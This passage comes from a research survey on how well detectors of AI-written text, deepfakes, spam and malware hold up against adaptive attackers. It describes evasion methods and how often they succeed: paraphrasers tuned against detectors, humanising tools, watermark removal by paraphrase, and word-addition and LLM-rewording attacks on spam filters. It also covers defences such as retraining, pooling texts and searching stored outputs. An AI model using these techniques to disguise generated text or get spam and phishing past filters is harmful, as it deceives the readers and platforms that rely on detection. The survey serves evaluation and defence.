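A detector's operator can respond by training it on evasive text. *MASH* (2026) trained a RoBERTa detector on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts rewritten to evade detection. The same attack then almost never succeeded in most subject areas, though the paper reports that the detector became less accurate on other text. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) tested detectors trained on DIPPER's paraphrases against a new paraphraser, GPT-5.1, and their AUC stayed above 0.94. This is encouraging, but a new paraphraser is an easier test than a generator tuned against the retrained detector.

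The operator also has to collect evasive text before retraining the detector on it. *GradEscape* (2025) compared retraining with a defence that paraphrases every text before classifying it, so that the detector cannot rely on surface differences in wording. Retraining did better only with more than 100 examples of evasive text. A platform may have only a handful of posts from a new account, as Zellers and colleagues assumed.

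Other researchers retrain the detector and the attacker in rounds. RADAR, a detector trained this way against a paraphraser, did much better than the other detectors that Cheng and colleagues attacked. When each detector's own scores guided the paraphraser, RADAR's AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.72, while RoBERTa-large's fell from 0.79 to 0.15. This difference is far greater than any between RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large. But at a 1% false positive rate, RADAR caught only 12% of the generated text before the attack and 3% after it.

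Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, trained a detector together with an attacker that replaces a few important words. A range of attacks succeeded against this detector 5.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for the best earlier defence. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, found that both this detector and RADAR, when given very few training examples, performed close to chance against an attack that rewrites the whole text. They trained their own detector in rounds against a language model that rewrites whole texts, and four attacks succeeded against it 10% of the time on average. Retraining works best against attacks like those in the training data.

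Some of these gains may also come with more false positives on human writing. Duan and colleagues also have a language model rewrite human texts during training, and they label the results as machine-made. A detector trained this way may learn to flag any text that an AI system has polished. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors after applying the same changes to human and machine text, and apparent gains in AUC under attack disappeared. For example, some detectors seemed to improve when invisible characters were inserted only into machine text, but they flagged up to 98% of human documents containing those characters.

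### Writing style and pooled texts

A detector can also use features that the attack leaves unchanged. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested a detector that compares a text's style with 100 examples from the original, untuned generator. After they tuned generators against Fast-DetectGPT, that detector's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, while the style detector's fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Tuning against the style detector itself was no more effective at evading it. A detector that used the same 100 examples but compared meaning instead of style had an AUC of only 0.67 before tuning, so the choice of features mattered more than the examples.

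The same researchers then trained a 7B paraphraser to imitate a particular person from 16 samples of that person's writing, and tuned it to evade a detector trained on its own output. Its rewritten Reddit comments evaded every detector the researchers tried when each comment was judged alone. The paraphraser took 5.6 seconds per text, compared with 0.55 seconds for a generator tuned against Fast-DetectGPT, and it changed the meaning somewhat.

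Averaging a detector's scores over several texts from the same source made detection possible again, as Chakraborty and colleagues' theory predicts. Five texts were enough to detect the generator tuned against Fast-DetectGPT. The new paraphraser's Reddit comments remained hard to detect in groups of up to 50, but its blog posts could be detected in groups of five. A university that keeps its students' earlier essays could use this method.

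### Watermarks and stored outputs

In one common watermarking scheme, software uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list at each step, and the generator favours green tokens. Anyone who knows how to recreate the lists can count the green tokens. If half the tokens in human text are green, a 200-token human passage will contain about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked passage with 140 would be almost six standard deviations above the human average. If a paraphrase reduced the count to 110, the excess would look much like chance variation.

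Paraphrasing weakens watermarks considerably. Cheng and colleagues tested this scheme and a variant, Unigram, that uses the same green list throughout. At a 1% false positive rate, the checkers caught nearly all the watermarked text before paraphrasing. After paraphrasing without feedback, they caught 30% with the first scheme and 61% with Unigram. When RoBERTa-large guided the paraphraser, they caught 13% and 29%, even though RoBERTa-large had no information about the watermarks.

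Krishna and colleagues proposed that the company running a generator store everything it produces and search the collection for passages similar in meaning to the text in question. This defence does not require a hidden signal. If a paraphraser changes the wording but keeps the meaning, the text still largely matches the stored original. They found that this method worked much better on paraphrased text than the other detectors they tested and remained practical as the collection grew.

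Like a watermark, this defence works only if whoever runs the generator cooperates. The company has to keep the copies and let others search them. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the watermark, and no company has a copy of the text.

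## Audits of AI-text and deepfake detectors on realistic material

An audit tests finished detectors on the kind of material their users receive. In laboratory work like the Grover experiment, the researchers know which generator wrote each item and have usually trained the detector on its output. An audit can instead reproduce the conditions a teacher or editor faces, where the text is often short or partly edited and comes from an unknown generator, and very few false accusations are tolerable.

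### Commercial text detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality) and a free one, the RoBERTa-base detector that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For every passage, four language models each wrote a counterpart on the same topic and of similar length. The table shows the share of machine-written passages that each detector missed when its threshold was set to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%.

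| Generator | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.05% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.15% | 2.9% | 13.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 99.7% |

The researchers set the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test, which makes every detector look slightly more accurate than it is. The ranking changed when detectors could wrongly flag at most 0.5% of human passages. Pangram still missed less than 0.4% of the text from any generator, while Originality missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of it, because it gave about 0.7% of human passages such high scores that it could stay under the limit only by flagging nothing.

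Companies do not publish the sizes of these generators, but Anthropic places Opus 4 in a higher tier than Sonnet 4. All three commercial detectors missed more of Opus 4's text than Sonnet 4's. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google sells as a fast and cheap model, does not fit this pattern, because its text was the hardest of the four for Pangram to detect and the easiest for Originality.

Detection was harder on short passages. Jabarian and Imas separately tested about 160 passages of under 50 words from each source. Outside news, Pangram missed at most 7% of any generator's passages in any genre. In news, it missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's passages and 11% of Gemini's. GPTZero missed up to 20% outside news and 44% of Opus 4's news passages. The news figures are all multiples of one ninth, so they are probably based on nine passages per generator. Originality returned no score for some of the short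 passages.

None of this shows whether Pangram is better because it is larger. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes GPTZero as a closed neural classifier trained on human writing and on text from several language models, but gives no parameter count for GPTZero or Pangram. Prices are at most a weak clue to how much compute each detector uses to run. Pangram was the cheapest of the three in the 2025 audit, at an average of 2.3 cents per passage, compared with 4.1 for Originality and 5.7 for GPTZero.

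Later audits with newer generators mostly produce the same ranking. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither misclassified any. With samples of that size, the true error rates could still be as high as about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives overall scores of 0.982 for Pangram, 0.909 for GPTZero, and 0.897 for both Originality and ImBD, an open detector. Pangram also did well in the comparison by Desai and colleagues, although one of them works for Pangram.

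### Edited and disguised text

The generators in these tests mostly wrote whole passages, and nobody edited them. Jabarian and Imas also ran every machine-written passage through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that rewrites AI text to sound human. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any genre, and none of the novel excerpts or résumés. Originality missed between 2% and 21%, depending on the genre. GPTZero missed no more than 7% before the rewriting and between 26% and 77% after it. It did worst on the novel excerpts, the longest texts in the collection.

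*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports much worse detection on scientific abstracts, with Pangram and GPTZero catching fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites after a similar humanising step. Either the rewriting method or the subject matter could explain the disagreement, so Pangram's success against StealthGPT is weak evidence about its performance against other tools.

In the same audit, neither detector flagged any untouched abstract from 2013 to 2015. After an AI system lightly edited those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. These flags would be correct under a journal policy that bans all AI use, but false accusations under one that allows language polishing. The detectors also flagged 15% and 9% of untouched abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI.

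Some products add a "mixed" label for such cases, and how a user treats it can matter more than which detector they choose. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram when only the "AI" label counted as a detection. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" label and less confident verdicts were also counted.

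*TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on the kinds of editing that people do on Wikipedia. Generators wrote the opening paragraph of a section from retrieved sources, continued a paragraph that a person had begun, summarised an article, or made a biased sentence more neutral. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write Wikipedia articles, four existing detectors correctly labelled between 92% and 98% of these and the matching human articles. On the editing tasks, the same detectors were between 47% and 73% accurate with the same generator, where guessing would score 50%.

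Some of that drop is due to length, since the articles had at least 250 words and some of the edits were single sentences. In a later experiment, classifiers trained on the editing tasks were about 64% accurate on neutralised English sentences and 80% on neutralised paragraphs. The edits were also more like human writing, because the source material and the instructions gave the generator less freedom.

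The same benchmark allows an indirect comparison of detector sizes. Quaremba and colleagues trained two classifiers, XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa, each with fewer than 300 million parameters. These averaged between 80% and 92% on everything except single sentences. The detectors that relied on 7B models or on GPT-3.5 did far worse. Binoculars, which ran on a pair of Qwen2.5-7B models, averaged at most 68% on any task.

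Training data mattered just as much for the classifiers. An mDeBERTa detector trained on ordinary machine-written Wikipedia articles scored 100% on other articles of that kind but 50% on the edits. When the model was trained on the edits instead, it scored 91% on edits and 93% on the ordinary articles. The first detector had relied heavily on formatting marks such as "==" and "#", which is another case of shortcut learning.

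### Successive generations of chat models

OpenAI released a public classifier for AI-written text in 2023 and withdrew it the same year. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026) reports that it caught 26% of AI-written text, wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and did particularly badly on texts of under 1,000 characters. If one text in ten were AI-written, only about a quarter of its flags would have been correct.

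David's University of Waterloo thesis tracks detection across successive generations of models, four from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. One of its detectors was Binoculars, a zero-shot test that compares perplexity with cross-perplexity. The table gives its AUC on the OpenAI models and the share of machine text it caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Generator | Academic: AUC | Academic: caught | News: AUC | News: caught | Stories: AUC | Stories: caught |
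|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 62% | 0.99 | 41% | 0.99 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0% | 0.97 | 1% | 0.98 | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.93 | 0% | 0.85 | 9% | 0.91 | 27% |
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 0% | 0.95 | 11% | 0.97 | 30% |

A detector with an AUC of 0.97 on news written by GPT-4o caught only 1% of it. On academic text, the detection rate for Anthropic's models fell from 49% for Claude 3 Opus to 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

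A much smaller detector, RoBERTa-base with 125 million parameters, did better when David fine-tuned it on text from each generator in turn. It caught 95% to 100% of that generator's text in every genre, including text from the newest models.

The same detectors did far worse on generators they had not trained on, and the losses were lopsided. These are the shares caught at a 1% false positive rate for the OpenAI models:

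| Trained on | GPT-3.5 text | GPT-4o text | GPT-4.1 text | o4-mini text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

A detector trained on GPT-3.5 caught 22% of o4-mini's text, while one trained on o4-mini caught 56% of GPT-3.5's. David concludes that detectors generally transfer better from newer models to older ones. Among the Anthropic models, the results support this only for the three Sonnet models. A detector trained on the older Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of the newer Claude 4 Sonnet's text, but one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught only 48% of Claude 3 Opus's.

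A school might want a false positive rate closer to 0.1%. To target this rate, David trained DeBERTa-v3-large on the pooled text of several generators, with extra training on the human texts that looked most like AI. In three runs that differed only in their random starting point, the detector trained on all eight generators caught 8%, 16% and 90% of GPT-4o's text. A version trained only on the four OpenAI models caught 73% on average, but with such a wide spread and only three runs per version, it is hard to tell whether the narrower training helped.

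### Deepfakes in circulation

Audits of deepfake detectors have found larger drops. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes shared on social media during 2024. The best open detector, used as released, had an AUC of only 0.58. The detectors' average AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic datasets used to evaluate them earlier.

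Commercial systems did better on the same material, though *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none reached 90% accuracy. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that the best commercial detector was 82% accurate on the images, while three open models scored between 61% and 69% even after fine-tuning. It counts 759 real pictures and 1,191 fakes in the image collection, so answering "fake" every time would score about 61%.

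The same paper also tested a better-tuned version of one of the open methods, a simple classifier on top of a standard pretrained vision model. The tuning raised its score from 63% in the original audit to 81%, leaving it one point behind the commercial leader.

In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025), who work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, tested six open detectors on more than 500,000 face swaps. They made the swaps from three collections of real photographs using two popular programs, SimSwap and Inswapper. They report in their summary that fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60%. In the full results, two of the six passed 60% on Inswapper and three on SimSwap.

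Results for a single detector varied just as widely. MAT had an AUC of 0.99 on SimSwap images made from everyday photographs and 0.49 on those made from high-resolution celebrity portraits. The AUC of SBI, the best detector on SimSwap, fell from 0.955 to 0.386 when the researchers shrank the fakes to 128 pixels. The generator was the same in each comparison, so its size cannot explain the differences.

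The size of that second fall may be misleading, because the researchers altered only the fakes. A detector that reacts to image quality can gain or lose accuracy under those conditions without any change in how well it recognises face swaps. MAT's overall AUC on SimSwap rose from 0.80 to 0.88 when they compressed the fakes.

Other audits show that a detector can work on only a narrow range of fakes. In *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026), detectors for general AI-generated video had AUCs of about 0.94 on such video and about 0.5 on face forgeries. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found that the best academic detectors reached an AUC of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos, and that government-developed detectors did worse. The paper suggests that the government teams trained on fakes from too few kinds of generator, which would be consistent with ScaleDF, where training on more varied fakes helped.

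### Commercial, open and general-purpose image detectors

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared five commercial services, 24 open detectors and seven general chat models that accept images on 79 fakes and 21 real photographs chosen to be difficult. Most of the images were small and heavily compressed. The table shows some results at each detector's standard threshold.

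| Detector | Kind | AUC | Fakes caught | Real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 0.979 | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 0.923 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 0.890 | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| DRCT | Open | 0.866 | 35% | 2 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Chat model | 0.791 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 0.702 | 25% | 0 of 21 |
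| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat model | 0.533 | 16% | 0 of 21 |

DRCT, a detector built specifically for generated images, ranked images better than any of the seven chat models. Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion total parameters, did little better than guessing, even though many of the fakes came from ordinary face-swapping tools. This is a fairly direct counterexample to the idea that size alone is enough. It doesn't show how well such a model could do after training on deepfakes, and newer chat models may have improved, as they did on text.

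Commercial services typically had the best results, but their range overlapped with that of the open detectors. Sightengine's AUC, for example, was below those of DRCT and three other open detectors. With only 21 real photographs, one more false alarm raises the false positive rate by almost five percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The commercial leaders may be larger than the open detectors, or they may have been trained on more recent fakes. Their makers have not disclosed size or training data, so both explanations remain possible.

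### Unfamiliar material or a larger generator

When a detector fails on a new generator, the generator is often bigger as well as unfamiliar. The two RoBERTa-base detectors, each with 125 million parameters, help separate the effects of size and unfamiliarity. At a 1% false positive rate, the one trained on GPT-2's output caught less than 1% of the text in Jabarian and Imas's audit. David's detector caught at least 95% of the text from each generator it had trained on. The generators in both audits were almost certainly far larger than the detectors. The test passages differed, but hardly enough to explain so wide a gap.

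Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, examined the same question with many more generators. They used 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. Detectors tested on the same version they were trained on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites at a 1% false positive rate.

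The researchers then trained detectors only on a company's earlier model versions, as an operator has to do when a new model comes out. For 18 of the 20 versions with a predecessor, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, the first model in Meta's Muse family whose weights anyone can download, at 3.8%. For the version just before Muse-Glimmer, the detectors had caught more than 99%.

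Differences in vocabulary explain the detectors' failures better than the generators becoming too advanced for them. Detectors trained on any of three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. If advances in the generators were the cause, the detectors should have kept working on older models like GPT-4. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detection carried over less well between versions whose word frequencies differed more (a rank correlation of −0.85). The collapses also appeared with a detector that only counts words and contains no neural network.

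This is strong evidence that the gap between training and use causes most of these failures, but weaker evidence about small generators, because audits seldom report them separately. Quaremba and colleagues included two 7B open models but averaged their main results over all six generators. They repeated the transfer test for Qwen2.5-7B, and detectors trained on ordinary articles failed on its edits just as they had on GPT-4o's.

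Commercial detectors have the same weakness. When Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram, it wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A low false positive rate protects honest authors, but it doesn't measure how much new AI text is getting through. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review.

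An operator could train a separate detector for every version and flag an abstract if any of them does. With 23 detectors, this caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Raising the thresholds to bring false positives back to about 1% made the detectors miss one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them. Training on many more examples did not solve the problem. A larger network might handle 23 styles at once better, and extra parameters seem more likely to help with that than with recognising a style the detector has never seen.

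## The record of spam filters and malware classifiers in use

Spam filters and antivirus products have spent decades facing opponents who adapt, far longer than detectors of AI-written text or deepfakes have. The defender usually has the size advantage. A large mail provider trains on billions of messages, while a spammer may need only a template and a list of addresses. Spam filters and antivirus products try to detect whether something is harmful rather than where it came from.

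### How added words beat the early filters

*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports that the first spam filters used hand-written rules and simple statistics, and often struggled with new tactics. By the early 2000s the most popular statistical filter was naive Bayes, which counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. A word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies, and the filter adds up the weights of all the words in a message. If "mortgage" is eight times as common in spam, its weight is log 8, or about 2.1. If "seminar" is eight times as common in legitimate mail, its weight is −2.1, and adding it to a message cancels out "mortgage", so a spammer can get a message through by adding words without removing any.

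In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated filtering as a game. The spammer gains something from each message that gets through and loses something with each change, so a change that loses more than it gains is not worth making. A spammer will not, for example, edit a message so much that it no longer helps sell the product. They used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, and gave the simulated spammer complete knowledge of the filter.

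They also built a filter that anticipates the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have changed into this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed.

| Spammer's change | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
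| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, up to 200 characters in total | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Both filters learned from the same messages and used the same word statistics, so the improvement came from information about how the spammer would behave. That information was perfect, which is unrealistic, and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. The ordinary filter still caught 73 messages after synonym replacement and none after word addition, so having to preserve the meaning did restrict the spammer. But synonym replacement was also harder for the anticipating filter to undo.

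When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, neither settled on a fixed set of words. The filter learned to treat the innocent words that the spammer added as signs of spam, so the spammer switched to others. The filter then learned that the first words were innocent again, and the spammer went back to them.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, gave the spammer much less information. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. Each used just under 290,000 features, so they were about the same size. At a false positive rate of 10%, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. (The rate was so high partly because users mislabel messages or disagree about what counts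 as spam.)

The next table shows how many words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam past the filter. Without access to it, the spammer guessed which words were innocent by comparing public text with public collections of spam. With access, the spammer sent test messages and saw which ones the filter blocked.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, best word list | 112 words | 149 words |
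| Quick search | 59 words, 3,083 test messages | 20 words, 4,262 test messages |
| Thorough search | 29 words, 61,982 test messages | 9 words, 68,987 test messages |

The filter that was more accurate on ordinary mail was easier to beat once the spammer could test it, because it gave a few words very large weights. After it was trained to use smaller weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words to beat it, but it was still more vulnerable than the other filter. In a later laboratory experiment with language models, Howe and colleagues similarly found that larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool on spam.

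Retraining worked much better than choosing a different filter. Word lists from the thorough search reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters with 5,000 recent messages, in which the spam contained added words, and gave these messages extra weight. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, and often slightly more. However, the final test used the same word lists, so it measured how well a filter adapts to a known attack. A spammer could search again, and the result would depend on whether the spammer or the filter's operator worked faster.

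The number of test messages worth sending also depends on what the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. A large provider has more data and computing power than a small one, but it is also a more rewarding target.

### Neural filters and Gmail's own figures

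Gmail added an artificial neural network to its spam filter in 2015, as The Verge's *Google's AI is warming up for world domination by killing inbox spam* reported at the time. In 2019, The Verge's *Gmail is now blocking 100 million extra spam messages every day* described further filters that Google had trained with TensorFlow, its machine-learning software. These filters blocked an extra 100 million messages a day, or about one for every ten users. Google said Gmail was already blocking 99.9% of spam.

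Google has since added a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. Google reports in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that this model by itself increased the amount of spam blocked by 20%, and that it checks about a thousand times as much user-reported spam as before. Google currently states in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute.

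These numbers cannot all refer to the same body of spam. Ten million messages a minute is about 14 billion a day, and if that is 99.9% of the total, around 14 million a day get through. The filters added in 2019 supposedly caught 100 million a day that had been getting through, which would require at least 100 billion spam messages a day. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam also cannot stop 20% more of it. The 20% may refer to a smaller category of messages that are harder to catch.

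The 99.9% figure is therefore poor evidence about detector size. It was the same before the 2019 filters and after the language model, but rounding could hide a large change, since halving the misses would only raise it to 99.95%. It also lacks a false positive rate, and a provider can count only the spam that it or its users eventually identify. The 35% drop in scams that users reported in their inboxes in the first month of one holiday season, compared with a year earlier, is more informative. Google credits several new security features for the drop, so the language model's share of it is unknown.

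### How much spam is AI-written, and whether it gets through

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025, AI wrote about 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. Barracuda, an email-security company, studied emails from February 2022 to April 2025 with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. Nobody knew which emails were AI-written, so the researchers calibrated their detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because almost anything flagged in those emails was a false positive.

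The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Attackers also seemed to use AI to reword the same message, perhaps to find out which versions got through. Barracuda suggests that these changes probably help emails evade filters. It cannot confirm this from its data, which include only emails that its own products detected. Even if AI wrote half of the spam that filters catch, it could have written a larger or smaller share of the spam they miss.

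Laboratory tests provide more direct evidence. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that combines rules with word statistics, classified up to 73.7% of spam as legitimate after a language model had reworded it. Replacing suspicious words with alternatives from a dictionary got past the filter at most 0.4% of the time. Rewording cost 0.17 cents per email. It is a version of the good-word attack that uses fluent sentences instead of added words, and the generator was far larger than the filter's word model. The result is strong evidence against relying on word statistics, but weak evidence about how a large neural filter would perform.

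A small detector can still easily recognise some AI-written phishing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) tested a small recurrent network that had learned from a larger model. It had trained only on older phishing and harmless emails, yet reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 spear-phishing emails written by language models. The older examples may have been useful because AI-written phishing also has to persuade the reader to open a link, send money or give up a password. However, the collection is small, and nobody had revised the emails to get past this detector.

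### Small and large language models as phishing detectors

*Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (Goldenits, König and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model received a website's address, a shortened version of its code and a list of common warning signs, and had to decide whether the site was a phishing site. The main test used 500 phishing sites and 500 harmless ones. Most models scored between 56% and 89%, and some with 10 billion to 20 billion parameters matched older ones with 70 billion. All the open models did worse than the best proprietary models.

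Size did not determine whether a model gave a usable answer. In a preliminary test with 80 inputs, each repeated five times, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters always replied in the required format. Qwen3 with 30 billion and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion each did so consistently on only two inputs. A limit on answer length cut off some of the replies. Size had a clearer effect on speed. The 1-billion-parameter Llama took half a second per site on average, while the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 took 23 seconds, even on faster hardware.

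Testing these models on equal numbers of phishing and harmless sites also makes them look more useful than they would be as general filters. Suppose a model catches 89% of phishing sites and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones. If one site in 1,000 is a phishing site, fewer than 1% of the model's alarms will be correct. Such a model could still help sort sites that users have reported, because phishing is much more common among them.

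A small model trained to detect phishing can do about as well as a much larger one that was not, as is also the case with text detectors. Lin, Liu and Fan (2025) found in *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* that models with about 3 billion parameters often did poorly when simply asked about an email. After fine-tuning on labelled emails with explanations, the small models came close to standard-sized ones. They also did well on several phishing collections they had not trained on.

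Large models still have trouble with ordinary spam. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a collection built from 3,300 real emails and 19,800 synthetic variants. Both models detected phishing well without any training on it, but they struggled to separate spam from valid mail. That distinction is partly subjective, since some people want the same promotional email that others consider spam, so a larger model cannot settle it from the text alone.

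### Evidence outside the message

Mail providers have evidence that a text detector examining an essay lacks. They can check whether the sender controls the domain in the address, how long that domain has been sending mail, how many messages it sends and where the links lead. They can also see what recipients do with the messages. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* found that the models' results depended on whether they received metadata as well as the text.

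Rewording a message leaves most of this evidence unchanged. A spammer can have a language model write a million versions of an advertisement, but the messages still need senders, and if they all link to the same shop, the email provider can block the shop's web address. If many recipients report a sender's messages as spam, the provider can block that sender without understanding the text.

Google asks senders to authenticate their mail, keep their spam complaint rate below 0.1% and avoid reaching 0.3%, according to a summary of its published rules by the unsubscribing service Leave Me Alone. A sender who delivers a million messages would reach the lower limit after 1,000 complaints. Google calculates the rate daily, so a campaign may run for hours before the rate reflects the complaints, and the spammer can then move to a new domain. But a new domain has no good history, and a provider can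 limit how much mail it accepts from one.

User reports also provide new labels, as they did for the Hotmail filters. A provider receives examples of a new spam campaign soon after it begins, while a university that receives an AI-written essay rarely learns for certain that AI wrote it. Some labels are wrong because people report newsletters they signed up for, and spammers can deliberately report legitimate mail. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can average out much of this noise, an advantage that comes from its number of users and doesn't depend on the number of parameters in its filter.

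Filters have the least evidence of this kind for targeted attacks. A request for a bank transfer sent to one finance director may come from a real account that the attacker has taken over, with a good history and no earlier complaints. The filter then has to rely much more on the message itself, so a more capable detector may help most with these attacks. Language models also make such messages cheaper to write. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* describes a study that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write more than 600 different emails aimed at British members of parliament, for a fraction of a cent each.

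Researchers have also reported that 86.4% of a set of AI-written phishing emails got past Gmail's phishing detection. That is hard to reconcile with a 99.9% blocking rate unless the two figures are for very different mail. Test emails may come from accounts with no record of abuse, and they don't draw many complaints, so the experiment resembles a targeted attack more than a mass campaign.

### Decision trees and neural networks on malware

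Several malware classifiers in the research literature are small. They use ensembles of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a file, such as whether one of its sections is unusually large or whether it has a valid signature. Each tree produces a score, and the classifier adds up these scores.

In 2018, Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth released EMBER, a public dataset for training malware classifiers. Their tree ensemble, with untuned settings, outperformed MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. Experts had chosen the features the trees used, whereas MalConv had to learn its own. The comparison therefore shows that good features can make up for a simpler model, but not that neural networks are unsuited to detecting malware.

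Later datasets were larger, with 1.1 million files in EMBER2018 and 20 million in SOREL-20M. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs of 0.996 and 0.998 for the tree ensembles released with these two datasets. The test files differed, so the small gain may not come from the extra data. Both scores leave little room for a larger model to do better on ordinary files.

VirusTotal is a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues collected 3.2 million files that people first submitted to it between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained an ensemble of 500 trees on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. Each tree had up to 64 end points with one score each, so the ensemble had at most 32,000 scores. RoBERTa-base, one of the smaller text detectors, has about 4,000 times as many parameters.

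At a 1% false positive rate, this small classifier caught 94.5% of the malware, but many uses require a false positive rate below 0.1%. For example, Google says Gmail's scanner processes more than 300 billion attachments a week. If nearly all of them are harmless, a 1% false positive rate would block about 3 billion of those every week.

### New malware and evasive malware

Two further tests in EMBER2024 used new or evasive malware. One used 75 malware families (groups of related programs) that were missing from the training data. The other, which Joyce and colleagues call the challenge set, used malware that none of the antivirus products had detected at first.

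The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct across thresholds from strict to loose. Unlike AUC, this number falls when malware is rarer in the test.

| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Share of test files | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from the last 12 weeks | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
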